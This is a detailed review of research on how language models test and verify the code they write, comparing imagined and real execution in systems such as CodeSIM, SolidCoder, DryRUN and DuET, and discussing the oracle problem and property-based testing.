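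Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, call the distance between a user's wishes and a formal specification the intent-specification gap. They divide a specification into a precondition P, which says which inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition Q, which says which outputs are acceptable. A proof that the code C is correct establishes that

$$\forall x, y:\quad P(x) \text{ and } y = C(x) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(x, y)$$

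A verifier could prove this for the faulty median function if P required an odd number of items. The postcondition could even state the full definition of the median, because the proof would not have to cover even-length lists.

Nair and colleagues built a small example of this kind of failure, in which the task was to return any integer larger than the input. One specification had the right postcondition, and it accepted all the correct outputs in their tests and rejected all the wrong ones. But no input could satisfy its precondition, so it allowed none of the required inputs. Formal specifications written as reference answers can also be wrong. One for the area of a triangle has a misplaced condition, so it would accept 999 as the area for a base of 2 and a height of 3.

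The table shows how these divisions line up. A dash means that a division has no category for the mismatch.

| Mismatch between | Lee and Huang | Sion and April | Qian and colleagues, Nair and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's wishes and the written request | – | Requirement gap | Intent-specification gap |
| The request and the model's plan or formal specification | Specification Gap | Part of the conformance gap | Incomplete coverage, intent-specification gap |
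| The specification and the program | – | Conformance gap | Failed proof |
| The specification and the tests | Specification Gap, if the plan omits the case | Evaluation gap | – |
| The program's behaviour and the model's verdict | Verification Gap | – | – |
| Assumed and real operating conditions | – | Model gap | – |

*TestSuiteBench* (2026) also distinguishes between reasons a reference program can fail a model-written test. The test may demand something the specification doesn't require, or the specification may be incomplete or misleading. The test may also have failed to start properly, in which case the failure is no evidence about the program.

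### Are the two errors independent?

Lee and Huang call the two errors "orthogonal", or independent, because fixing one does not fix the other. The median example supports this, since either error can occur there without the other.

Let m be the chance that a model misses the case that would expose a bug, and e the chance that it misjudges the code when it does consider that case. The chance that the bug escapes is

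$$P(\text{escape}) = m + (1-m)\,e$$

With m = 0.3 and e = 0.2, the bug escapes 44 percent of the time. Considering every case reduces this to 20 percent, and running the code reduces it to 30 percent. Doing both reduces it to zero if the tester knows the right answers. Running the code therefore lowers the escape rate by 14 percentage points when the model misses some cases and by 20 points when it misses none. Each remedy helps more when combined with the other, even if neither error makes the other more likely.

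The two errors may also share a cause. Suppose the model believes that the median is always a single item from the list. It plans a test for [1, 2, 3, 4], expects 3, writes the one-line function and runs it. The test passes even though the correct median is 2.5. This counts as a specification error because the model never considered averaging the two middle items, but adding more cases of the same kind wouldn't reveal it. Lee and Huang acknowledge that when one model writes the code, the properties and the tests, the same bias can affect all three. They also cite an ablation as evidence of independence, but removing parts of a system shows what each part contributes, not whether the errors have a common cause.

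Something similar happens in the log that Lee and Huang reproduce. GPT-4o's function checks whether a list contains two close numbers by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. To challenge it, GPT-4o wrote a test with NaN ("not a number") and stated that the function should return False for any list containing NaN. GPT-4o, acting as judge, approved this test, and the function passed it on [1.0, NaN, 3.0] with a threshold of 0.5. On [1.0, NaN, 1.1], the function would also return False, because NaN disrupts the sorting and separates the two close numbers. The right answer is True, since 1.0 and 1.1 differ by only 0.1, but False would be correct under the test's rule.

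Adding missed requirements to a specification can also make a program harder to prove, because the code must satisfy more conditions and the verifier must prove more. Qian and colleagues had a model list the requirements one by one before writing the specification. For Kimi-K2.7-Code on the Rust problems, average coverage of the requirements rose from 70 to 76 percent, but the number of proved programs fell from 91 to 60 out of 100.

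Separating the tester from the programmer might prevent shared mistakes. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services, five times each, and write tests for them. They measured how many of 46 planted faults different sets of tests caught. Tests from the session that wrote the code caught 85.1 percent on average. Tests by the same model in a fresh session, which began from the specification alone and saw the code only later, caught 95.4 percent. GPT-5.5, following the same procedure as the fresh session, caught 85.1 percent, though comparing two models can't separate the benefit of a different model from a difference in ability.

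One requirement was that a repeated payment request must not charge a user twice, even if the user has logged in again. Claude's programs handled this correctly, but its tests never checked it. A model can therefore handle a case in its code but omit it from its tests. All of Claude's programs passed the hidden tests, so the study couldn't measure how well a fresh session protects against a misunderstanding that affects both the code and its tests.

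## Does replacing imagined runs with real ones produce better code?

Real runs probably do lead to better code than imagined ones, but the direct evidence amounts to a few dozen programming problems. Most of it comes from SolidCoder, which Lee and Huang built on an earlier system, CodeSIM, and which solves slightly more problems. But the two systems differ in several ways, and each uses both kinds of run. CodeSIM runs its programs on the sample tests before submitting them, and SolidCoder still has the model imagine some runs.

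### How CodeSIM works

Islam, Ali and Parvez (2025), in *CODESIM*, have one model plan, write and debug a program, with a separate prompt for each job:

1. The model recalls a similar problem, solves it, and writes a plan for the new problem.
2. It works through the plan on a sample input and compares the result with the expected output. If they differ, it revises the plan.
3. It turns the plan into a program.
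4. A computer runs the program on the sample tests. If the program passes them all, CodeSIM submits it.
5. If the program fails, the model traces it on an input it got wrong, looks for the bug and writes a new version, which goes back to step 4.

On HumanEval, CodeSIM tries up to five plans, with up to five debugging attempts for each. If no program passes, it submits the last one.

In CodeSIM, the model can therefore approve a plan based on an imagined run, but not a program. When it traces a program in step 5, its prompt already includes the statement that the program is wrong. In the published algorithm, real runs of the sample tests determine whether a program is accepted, although Lee and Huang write that mental simulation provides the "terminal verdict". A faulty program is accepted when those tests miss its bug. CodeSIM would have caught the faulty list rotation, for instance, if [1,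 2, 3] had been one of the samples.

Islam and colleagues reproduce in full an example that includes both an imagined run and a real one. The task is to return the even digits between two numbers. In the problem's examples, the inputs 2 and 8 give [2, 4, 6, 8], while 10 and 14 give an empty list, because no single digit lies between them. The model's plan collected even numbers instead of even digits. The model's imagined run of the plan on 2 and 8 correctly gave [2, 4, 6, 8], and the model approved the plan without changes.

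The program then failed its real test on 10 and 14, where it returned [10, 12, 14]. The model's imagined run on this input was also correct and helped explain the failure. This time, the model identified the task as one about digits. If the problem had not included that third example, CodeSIM would have submitted the wrong program, even though the model's imagined run was accurate.

Islam and colleagues measured what the imagined runs contribute by removing them from planning, debugging, or both. They used GPT-4o on the 164 HumanEval problems.

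| Imagined runs used in | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither planning nor debugging | 92.1% | 151 |
| Planning only | 93.3% | 153 |
| Debugging only | 93.3% | 153 |
| Both | 95.1% | 156 |

Adding imagined runs therefore helped a system that was already running its sample tests solve five more problems. Some of this gain may come from the extra chances to revise a plan or program, regardless of the traces' quality. The table also can't show whether real runs would have worked better, because none of the four versions replaces an imagined run with a real one.

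More tests with known answers also help. HumanEval problems come with 2.82 sample tests on average. When Islam and colleagues added five more from an extended version of the benchmark, GPT-3.5's score rose from 86 to 89 percent. Even HumanEval's hidden tests miss faults. With GPT-4o, CodeSIM scored 95.1 percent on HumanEval but 87.2 percent on HumanEval+, which tests the same problems more thoroughly, a difference of 13 problems.

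### SolidCoder, step by step

SolidCoder keeps CodeSIM's outline and makes five additions, whose initials spell "SOLID". Their names are in brackets below.

1. The model lists three edge cases and writes a plan that handles them (shift-left planning, after the programmers' term for moving checks to an earlier stage).
2. It works through the plan on sample inputs and revises it if necessary, as in CodeSIM.
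3. It writes the program.
4. It traces the program on a sample input, keeping track of the variables, and reports whether it has found an error (intermediate simulation).
5. It writes a test meant to break the program, usually by asserting something about the output (oracle-based assertions).
6. A computer runs this test in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access, and stops it after five seconds (live execution).
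7. If the program fails, SolidCoder stores the test (defensive accumulation), the model changes the program, and the process returns to step 5. This loop ends as soon as a program passes a test, or after three rounds.
8. A computer runs the program on the sample tests and all the stored tests. If the program passes, SolidCoder submits it. If not, the model gets up to five attempts at debugging, and then starts again with a new plan.

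SolidCoder also tries up to five plans. If a program passes the first test in step 5, SolidCoder doesn't run a second model-written test on it. The function that looks for two close numbers in a list passed the NaN test, so the loop ended after six calls to GPT-4o and about 21 seconds in total. If it had contained a bug that neither this test nor the samples exposed, SolidCoder would still have submitted the function.

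The stored tests also protect less than their name suggests, because SolidCoder keeps only the tests that a program has failed. Lee and Huang describe them as a guarantee that a fixed bug can't return unnoticed, but SolidCoder discards the test that ends the loop. If the program then fails a sample, debugging can break what that test had confirmed. SolidCoder also never empties the store between plans, so if a wrong test gets in, correct programs will keep failing until SolidCoder runs out of attempts and submits its latest program.

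For a program that works the first time, SolidCoder uses more imagined runs than CodeSIM. Both have the model work through the plan, but SolidCoder also has it trace the finished program. Lee and Huang keep this trace as a filter that takes little compute, and base the final decision on the real run, which can catch bugs that the trace misses. But if the model wrongly finds an error while tracing, it may change a correct program before any test has run.

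### Results and costs

Lee and Huang compared the two systems on three benchmarks, using GPT-4o, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast. The scores below are pass@1 in percent. The number of extra problems is calculated from the scores, and one of the totals, 127 of 165 for GPT-4o on CodeContests, matches a log in Lee and Huang's released code. The last two columns give average tokens per problem, in thousands.

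| Benchmark and model | CodeSIM | SolidCoder | Extra problems solved | Tokens, CodeSIM | Tokens, SolidCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-4o | 95.1 | 95.7 | 1 of 164 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| HumanEval, GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2 | 98.2 | 0 of 164 | 5.6 | 40.9 |
| HumanEval, Grok-4.1-Fast | 97.6 | 97.6 | 0 of 164 | 14.3 | 47.8 |
| CodeContests, GPT-4o | 72.7 | 77.0 | 7 of 165 | 20.9 | 31.9 |
| CodeContests, GPT-OSS-120B | 87.9 | 92.1 | 7 of 165 | 28.3 | 58.3 |
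| CodeContests, Grok-4.1-Fast | 95.2 | 98.2 | 5 of 165 | 35.0 | 96.7 |
| APPS, GPT-4o | 23.3 | 26.7 | 5 of 150 | 49.3 | 60.4 |
| APPS, GPT-OSS-120B | 39.3 | 40.7 | 2 of 150 | 73.3 | 177.4 |
| APPS, Grok-4.1-Fast | 41.3 | 42.0 | 1 of 150 | 266.5 | 520.9 |

SolidCoder never scored lower than CodeSIM, but the HumanEval results are almost no evidence of which is better. With GPT-4o, SolidCoder solved only one more problem, and Lee and Huang took the CodeSIM score from the earlier paper instead of running the system again. For Grok, their results table gives CodeSIM 97.6 percent and their cost table gives it 97.0, also a one-problem difference. Islam and colleagues had already found a larger gain on this benchmark by adding LDB, a debugger that runs a program in small blocks and records the real values of its variables. With GPT-4o, LDB raised CodeSIM's score from 95.1 to 97.6 percent, or by four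 problems.

The gains on CodeContests are more convincing because all three models improved by a similar amount. The strength of the evidence for any one model depends on how many problems it solved only with SolidCoder and how many it solved only without it, but Lee and Huang report only the totals. For example, GPT-4o might have gained seven problems with SolidCoder and lost none. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all seven would go the same way one time in 64. But if it gained 12 problems and lost 5, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven.

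Lee and Huang attribute the differences between benchmarks to difficulty. They say HumanEval is too easy to leave much room for improvement, while APPS is so hard that models rarely find a workable algorithm, which checking can't fix. They place CodeContests in between. The explanation for HumanEval is sound, but the one for APPS is doubtful. With SolidCoder, Grok solves 98.2 percent of CodeContests problems but only 42.0 percent of those in APPS, even though some APPS problems are introductory. Ambiguous descriptions, which Lee and Huang also mention, or faulty hidden tests may be lowering the APPS score, and more checking by the model wouldn't help much with either.

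The choice of model mattered more than the system. When Lee and Huang simply asked Grok to write a program for each CodeContests problem, it solved 79.4 percent, more than GPT-4o solved with all of SolidCoder's steps.

SolidCoder's extra checks use a lot of tokens. GPT-4o used about 50% more tokens on CodeContests, or roughly 260,000 extra tokens for every additional problem it solved. On HumanEval, GPT-OSS-120B used seven times as many tokens and solved no more problems. On APPS, Grok used about 38 million extra tokens across the 150 problems and solved one more. Lee and Huang suggest using a shorter process for easy problems and the full one for hard problems.

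The comparison between SolidCoder and CodeSIM didn't hold compute equal. Both had the same limits on plans and debugging attempts, but SolidCoder's test loop allows up to three further repairs for each plan. Islam and colleagues found that CodeSIM scores higher when allowed more plans and repairs, so extra attempts could account for some of SolidCoder's advantage. A fairer comparison might give CodeSIM as many tokens as SolidCoder, perhaps by running it several times and choosing among the results.

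### What each part contributes

To find out which additions mattered, Lee and Huang removed them one at a time and ran GPT-4o on CodeContests again. In one version, the model reasoned in text about whether the program would work instead of running it in a sandbox. In another, they kept the real run but removed the assertions, so a test could detect only a crash. The table also includes CodeSIM and a single direct prompt for comparison.

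| Version | Score (%) | Problems solved, of 165 | Points below full SolidCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SolidCoder | 77.0 | 127 | – |
| CodeSIM | 72.7 | 120 | 4.3 |
| Without stored tests | 70.3 | 116 | 6.7 |
| Imagined runs in place of real ones | 69.1 | 114 | 7.9 |
| Without assertions | 65.4 | 108 | 11.6 |
| Without the imagined trace of the program | 64.0 | ? | 13.0 |
| Without edge cases | 53.3 | 88 | 23.7 |
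| Direct prompt | 42.4 | 70 | 34.6 |

Lee and Huang conclude that missed edge cases are the main reason models fail on these problems, and that real runs catch a separate kind of error. They also describe the contributions of the parts as nearly additive, meaning that each part adds its own share to the total. The numbers don't fit that description. The five drops add up to

$$23.7 + 13.0 + 11.6 + 7.9 + 6.7 = 62.9$$

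points, but the whole system gains only 34.6 points over a direct prompt, and much of that gain comes from the steps it shares with CodeSIM.

The drops from removing each part can add up to more than the total gain if the parts depend on each other. If two parts together solve ten extra problems but neither helps alone, removing either one loses all ten, so the two drops add up to twenty. SolidCoder's parts depend on each other to some extent. The assertions are of little use unless something checks them, and there would be no tests to store if the model wrote none.

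This kind of dependence can't easily explain why every reduced version did worse than CodeSIM, which has none of the five additions. SolidCoder without stored tests keeps the other four but solved four fewer problems than CodeSIM. The version without edge cases solved 32 fewer than CodeSIM. CodeSIM doesn't ask for edge cases either, so their absence can't fully explain that gap.

Several explanations are possible. CodeSIM's planning prompt asks the model to recall a similar problem and choose a suitable algorithm, while the one Lee and Huang print for SolidCoder asks only for edge cases and a plan. The test loop may also do harm when the plan is poor, because the model keeps rewriting its program in response to tests it wrote itself. Scores also vary by chance from run to run, but they are very unlikely to vary by as many as 32 problems. The released code has a switch for each of the five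 additions, and a run with all five off would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

The imagined trace sits awkwardly with the paper's guiding principle, "don't imagine—execute". Removing it lowered the score by 13.0 points, compared with 7.9 for replacing the real runs. The prompt for this step asks the model to go through the program line by line, track its variables and predict the output. This checks the code's behaviour, so by Lee and Huang's own definitions it belongs with verification. They count it under specification instead, which makes the ablation look like stronger evidence that missed cases are the main problem. Once the trace is reclassified, the only support left for that claim is the 23.7-point drop, which the comparison with CodeSIM has already made hard to interpret.

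The 64.0 percent score without the trace also doesn't match any whole number of problems out of 165, since 105 would be 63.6 percent and 106 would be 64.2. It would fit 105 out of 164, so one problem may be missing from that run, or the figure may be a misprint. The 65.4 percent for the version without assertions matches 108 problems only if Lee and Huang truncated the figure instead of rounding it. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the order of the results.

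The model solved 108 problems with real runs that could detect only crashes, and 114 with imagined runs. A test can crash a correct program by giving it an input that the problem rules out, and the model may then damage the program while trying to fix it. This might explain the result, but Lee and Huang didn't look into it, and a difference of six problems could also be chance. Either way, the result gives no sign that running code helps when the system can't judge the output.

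### What the swap itself shows

The paper's closest test of this question compares two versions, one that runs extra tests on a computer and one in which the model imagines running them. Both versions used the same planning and the same imagined trace, and both ran the sample tests for real. GPT-4o solved 127 of 165 problems when the extra tests were run for real and 114 when it imagined running them. This comparison covers only one stage of the process, with one model on one benchmark.

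Lee and Huang interpret these 13 problems as cases in which the model would have approved faulty code. Some probably are, but 13 is a net difference between two totals, and false rejections could also contribute to it. If the model imagines that a correct program fails, it will try to repair the program and may break it. This could happen fairly often, since Jin and Chen found that models often reject correct code when they review it. Real runs would be better in either case, but only false acceptances fit Lee and Huang's account of the gap.

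Lee and Huang acknowledge several limits to their study. They ran the ablation only with GPT-4o on CodeContests, and left equal-cost comparisons and ablations on other benchmarks for later. They excluded Gemini and Claude models because of the cost. Real execution works only for Python, and the model can assert properties that a correct program need not have.

Lee and Huang can't rule out that the models had seen the benchmark problems in training. CodeContests has been public since 2022, before any of the three models came out. They argue that the comparison between systems is still fair because both ran under the same conditions. That is reasonable for the ranking, but the size of the gain might differ on problems the models had never seen.

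### A system that never runs its code

Silva and Perera (2026), in *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, compared CodeSIM with their own system, DryRUN, on 80 LiveCodeBench problems published after March 2025, later than the models' reported training data. DryRUN never runs the program and gets no sample tests. To keep sample tests out of DryRUN's input, they had a model replace the examples in each problem description with a description of the input and output format, then checked the results by hand.

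In DryRUN, the model writes a plan, improves it twice and turns it into a program. It then makes up an input, traces the program on it, and uses the trace to revise the plan and rewrite the program. After two such rounds, it polishes and submits the code. Silva and Perera ran every system three times on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, both with minimal reasoning. The table gives the average pass@1 in percent and the standard deviation across the three runs.

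| System | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, with examples | 40.8 ± 1.9 | 60.4 ± 1.9 |
| Direct prompt, without examples | 46.3 ± 4.5 | 62.9 ± 0.7 |
| CodeSIM | 64.2 ± 7.5 | 74.6 ± 1.9 |
| DryRUN | 67.5 ± 2.5 | 69.6 ± 3.1 |

DryRUN used about 30 percent fewer tokens than CodeSIM. It scored slightly better with one model and slightly worse with the other, but three runs are too few to tell which is better. CodeSIM's score with GPT-5 mini had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which is larger than the 4.3-point gain that SolidCoder showed with GPT-4o on CodeContests. Lee and Huang tested SolidCoder on more problems and used GPT-4o's least random setting, so their scores probably vary less, but they report no repeated runs to show how much less.

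Silva and Perera's own ablation suggests that something other than imagined runs explains DryRUN's success, although its results at first seem to show that imagined runs can replace real ones. They added DryRUN's steps one at a time for GPT-5 mini on the 37 hardest problems, for a total of 111 attempts over three runs.

| Steps included | Score (%) | Successful attempts, of 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 27.9 | 31 |
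| Plan | 43.2 | 48 |
| Plan with two rounds of improvement | 48.6 | 54 |
| The same, plus one imagined run | 47.7 | 53 |
| The same, plus two imagined runs | 49.5 | 55 |
| The same, plus final polish | 53.2 | 59 |

Planning and improving the plan added 23 successes, while two imagined runs added one. Silva and Perera suggest that the first trace exposes flaws and the second stabilises the repairs, but a difference of one or two attempts is too small to support this. DryRUN keeps up with CodeSIM mainly because it plans more carefully and revises more often. Its results are therefore weak evidence for the value of mental simulation, and SolidCoder's gains may also come partly from extra planning and revision.

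Silva and Perera argue that CodeSIM has an "overconfidence gap", because it accepts programs that pass easy sample tests and then fail the hidden ones. On the hardest problems, CodeSIM produced more such programs than any other method they tested. This is partly because CodeSIM repairs programs until they pass the samples. A program that would have failed both sets of tests may then fail only the hidden ones, so it counts towards the gap even though it is no worse than before.

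Real feedback can also make the model careless about its imagined run. In one problem that involved arithmetic with large numbers, CodeSIM gave GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash a failing sample and asked it to trace the program. The model listed the steps without calculating them, noted the reported failure, and concluded that the program was wrong. This added nothing to the test report, and the model still didn't know where the bug was. In DryRUN, on the same problem, the model chose a list of four small numbers and traced the program through to its output. A real run is better at showing that a program fails, but the model still has to work out why.

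A weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, did much worse without real runs, solving 6 of the 18 easy problems with DryRUN compared with 13 with CodeSIM. It often wrote code with syntax errors, which any real run would reveal at once. It also had trouble following DryRUN's longer instructions, so the missing runs may not explain the whole difference.

### The same model with real and imagined feedback

*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* has the most controlled comparison of real and imagined runs. It gave the same trained version of CWM either real or simulated results for the sample tests. With real results, the model scored 2.1 points higher on CodeContests and 1.5 points higher on LiveCodeBench, or about six more problems out of 282 and four more out of 287. The difference on CodeContests nearly disappeared when the model had ten chances at each problem. It then solved 80.6 percent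 using real results and 80.2 percent using simulated ones.

These differences are much smaller than the 7.9 points that GPT-4o lost in Lee and Huang's ablation. This would make sense if real runs help a model less when it already predicts execution well, since CWM had extra training in predicting execution and GPT-4o had none. The two experiments also used different problems, and CWM simulated sample tests with known answers, while GPT-4o simulated tests it had written itself.

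Simulated feedback sometimes made programs worse. On CodeContests, it led CWM to fix a wrong program on 10.4 percent of the problems and break a correct one on 5.0 percent. This raised the share of correct programs from 57.8 percent for the first drafts to 63.2 percent for the final versions. But CWM reached 60.8 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning, with no feedback, so more than half of the gain only made up for weaker first drafts.

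Even real runs of the sample tests left many faulty programs undetected. On CodeContests, 86.1 percent of the final programs passed every sample test, but only 65.3 percent passed the hidden tests. At least a fifth of the programs therefore passed all the samples but were wrong or too slow. On LiveCodeBench, the share was about a quarter. Running the same samples again can't expose these faults, so the system needs other inputs and some way to tell whether the outputs are right.

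## How can a run expose an error when the right answer is unknown?

If a program crashes or exceeds its time limit, a tester can see that something is wrong without knowing the right answer. Most wrong programs, though, finish and return an output, and the tester then needs an oracle, which is some way to judge that output.

On a new problem, the right answer is what the program is supposed to find. Software testers have long known Lee and Huang's missing-oracle problem as the oracle problem. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, calls it increasingly relevant because non-experts now rely on generated code they can't check.

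### Asking the model for the answer

The model can predict what the program should output. A computer then runs the program and compares the real result with that prediction, but the test still depends on the model's mental simulation. A faulty program passes if the prediction contains the same mistake, and a correct program fails if the prediction is wrong.

Islam and colleagues tried this with CodeSIM on HumanEval. They asked ChatGPT twice for five extra tests per problem, including edge cases, and kept only the tests that appeared in both responses. CodeSIM's score fell from 86 to 78 percent, a loss of about 13 of the 164 problems. Lee and Huang mistakenly report a drop of 9.3 percentage points, but 9.3 percent is the drop relative to the original score.

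Five extra tests with known answers had raised the same score to 89 percent, so the predicted answers are the likely cause of the drop. Islam and colleagues don't report how many of them were wrong, but even one wrong test can make CodeSIM reject a correct program and break it while trying to repair it. If each predicted answer had a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would be right for only 77 percent of the problems. Asking the model twice removes only the mistakes it doesn't repeat.

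Lee and Huang conclude that the experiment failed because it asked for exact outputs. They propose checking properties of the output instead.

### Weak and strong properties

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define a property check formally. Let f be the program, let pre(x) state that x is a valid input, and let P(x, f(x)) state that the output has the required property. The program should satisfy

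$$\forall x:\quad pre(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

A program usually has too many possible inputs to try them all, so a test samples some. A generator produces valid inputs, the computer runs the program on each, and the oracle evaluates P. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, tries 100 inputs by default. When an input fails, Hypothesis searches for a smaller one that also fails, which makes the bug easier to understand.

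Lee and Huang's examples of properties are that the output has the same length as the input and that it contains the same items in some order (a permutation). Every correct rotation has both properties, but so does [2, 3, 1], the faulty rotation program's output for [1, 2, 3] and k = 1. A test that checked only these two properties would therefore pass the faulty output. A stronger property is that for k = 1 the last item moves to the front. The faulty output fails this check because it starts with 2 instead of 3.

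The table lists some properties of the output for [1, 2, 3] and k = 1, from weakest to strongest.

| Property | Does [2, 3, 1] pass? | Outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| It is a list of three items | Yes | Unlimited |
| It is a permutation of the input | Yes | 6 |
| It is a permutation that starts with the input's last item | No | 2 |
| It starts with the input's last item, followed by the others in their original order | No | 1 |

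A property is stronger if it rules out more wrong outputs. The third property catches the faulty rotation but still accepts the reversed list, [3, 2, 1]. Only the right answer satisfies the fourth, but anyone who can write that property has already worked out what the program must do for k = 1. Properties that are easy to state tend to let many errors through, while a property that catches every error fully defines the right answer. Naziri and colleagues give a similar example for sorting, where a program that drops items still passes a check that its output is in order.

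Whether a run exposes the error also depends on the input. For [1, 2] and k = 1, rotating left and rotating right both give [2, 1], so the faulty program passes even the strongest check in the table.

In Lee and Huang's own illustration of the rotation bug, the test compares the output with the exact answer, [3, 1, 2]. The example therefore shows that a real run catches the bug when the answer is known, but not that a property check would catch it when the answer is unknown.

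Some problems have few useful properties to check. The loop that counts stretches of zeros and ones, for example, prints a single number. The string 00110 has 15 stretches in total, so the answer must lie between 0 and 15, but checking that range would not rule out 7, when the correct answer is 9. A tester could write a slow program that tries every stretch and compare the two programs on short strings, but the slow program would also have to be right. Lee and Huang acknowledge that property checks work best when the structure of an output reveals something about its correctness, and less well when the answer must be nearly exact.

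### Properties that compare two runs

A metamorphic property relates the outputs of two runs whose inputs differ in a known way. For example, reordering a list should not change the output of GPT-4o's function that checks whether the list contains two close numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the function returns False for [1.0, NaN, 1.1] and True for [NaN, 1.0, 1.1]. At least one answer must be wrong, and a tester can see this without deciding how the function should treat NaN.

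Metamorphic properties can also be too weak to expose a bug. Rotating a list of n items by k places and then by n − k places should restore the original. Rotating it twice by one place should give the same result as rotating it once by two. Both properties hold for left rotation as well as right rotation, so the faulty program satisfies them for every input.

### How good are the properties that models write?

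According to the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), Vikram and colleagues found that the properties models wrote were often trivial or false. A typical trivial property was that a function returns a value of the right type.

Newer models can write properties that find real bugs in widely used software. Naziri and colleagues tested Agentic-PBT, a prompt that directs a coding agent to read a program's code and documentation, write property-based tests and run them. If the agent decides a failure is a false alarm, it revises the test. The researchers ran Agentic-PBT with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the compiler Clang and the job scheduler cronie. For 78 percent of the tests, the property came from the program's documentation.

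According to cronie's manual, a job scheduled for every second day of the week runs on Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. The agent wrote 92 lines of Python that calculated the run times from the manual's rules and compared them with cronie's own list. For one period that began on a Sunday, cronie's list also included midnight on Monday. In PostgreSQL, the agent used two functions to find the first value in the same range of rows. One returned a value and the other returned nothing, so at least one was wrong.

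The researchers filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated reports by other people. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected 3, and had not yet responded to the rest. But most failing tests did not reveal a bug. Two of the researchers examined a random 30 of the 627 distinct failures and judged only 9 to be real bugs. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from 17 to 48 percent.

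Newly generated code probably has more bugs than mature software, so a larger share of test failures might come from real bugs. But because a new program has no manual, the model must derive the properties to test from the problem statement alone. Someone still has to decide whether the program or the test is wrong.

### SolidCoder's test writer and Judge

In SolidCoder, the model makes this decision. One prompt contains the problem and the finished program, with instructions to find a weak assumption in the code and write a test that calls the function with a "breaking input" and asserts something about the result. Lee and Huang describe this as a request for properties instead of exact outputs, but the wording doesn't rule out exact outputs. In the log they reproduce, GPT-4o asserted that the close-numbers function returns False for two particular lists. When a function returns only True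 or False, a useful assertion about a single call almost has to state the exact answer.

The model then receives a second prompt to act as an "impartial Judge" and decide whether the test is valid. It must check whether the input satisfies the problem's constraints, whether the asserted output is logically correct, and whether the test is fair. To check the asserted output, the model again needs to know the right one.

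In the log, the Judge correctly wrote that a NaN in the list should not affect whether two other numbers count as close, then immediately approved the faulty NaN rule.

Showing the test writer the code also risks producing tests that repeat the code's errors. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study by Konstantinou and colleagues, which found that expected results written by models tend to describe what a program does instead of what it should do. In a follow-up, tests generated from faulty code caught about 14 percent of faults, down from 25 percent. A model that reads `lst[k:] + lst[:k]` might assert that the first k items move to the end, so the faulty rotation would pass.

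Ma had models write expected results from plain-language requirements, without showing them the code or any examples. Those expected results agreed more closely with the requirements than with what the program did. Lee and Huang didn't test a version of SolidCoder that hides the code from the test writer, so it is unclear how much hiding the code would help.

### DuET: combining real runs with traced pseudocode

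DuET improves the prediction of expected outputs by combining two methods that tend to fail for different reasons. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, give a model a problem and a test input but no program, as in LiveCodeBench's test-output task. It predicts the output in three steps:

1. The model writes pseudocode, an informal outline of an algorithm, and turns it into a program. A computer runs the program on the input. Ten repetitions give ten outputs.
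2. The model separately writes ten more pieces of pseudocode and traces each one on the input in text, which gives another ten outputs. If these don't all agree, DuET falls back on outputs that the model predicts directly from the problem.
3. The outputs vote. If all the outputs from one method agree, their votes count double.

For example, suppose six of the ten programs for the rotation problem return [2, 3, 1] and four return [3, 1, 2], while all ten traces give [3, 1, 2]. The right answer, [3, 1, 2], gets 4 votes from the programs and 20 from the traces, and the wrong one gets 6.

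A program can contain an error that the pseudocode doesn't. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the task allows certain numbers in a list to be swapped and asks for the smallest possible ordering. The pseudocode was right, but the program didn't sort the positions before filling them. When the model traced the pseudocode, it sorted them and got the right answer.

Tracing can also fail when the program is correct. In another example, the task is to delete as few digits as possible from 2245047 to leave a multiple of 25. The answer is 2, because deleting the last two digits leaves 22450. The number has only one zero and ends in 47, but the model's trace had it ending in two zeros, which led to the conclusion that no deletions were necessary.

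The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo predicted the right output on 442 LiveCodeBench problems. Every method used a majority vote.

| Method | Right outputs (%) |
|---|---|
| Predict directly from the problem | 74.2 |
| Trace pseudocode | 74.1 |
| Run generated programs | 75.5 |
| Trace both pseudocode and programs | 73.6 |
| Run and trace generated programs | 77.4 |
| DuET | 81.1 |

DuET is 5.6 points better than running generated programs alone. Han and colleagues' headline gain of 13.6 points compares DuET with GPT-4 Turbo's score of 67.5 percent without voting. DuET also collects twice as many outputs as the single methods, but that probably isn't the main reason for its gain, since combining two kinds of tracing brought no improvement and the double votes add only 0.3 points.

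On a smaller set of 76 problems, when the generated code was correct, running it always gave the right output, while tracing pseudocode was right 86.7 percent of the time and DuET 97.3 percent. When the code was faulty, running it still gave the right output 39.4 percent of the time, since a faulty program can be right on some inputs. Tracing was right 53.9 percent of the time and DuET 51.1 percent. In each group, DuET was slightly less accurate than the better of the other two methods, but a user doesn't know in advance which group a problem belongs to. Tracing was often the better method for runs of up to about 100 steps and became less reliable after that.

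DuET's predicted outputs can help choose among programs. Han and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 20 programs for each of 554 easy problems and ranked them by how well they matched the predicted outputs on five test inputs. A program picked at random was correct 33.9 percent of the time. Choosing with DuET raised this to 57.4 percent. The rate was 54.2 percent when the model predicted the outputs directly and 48.6 percent when the outputs came only from running generated code.

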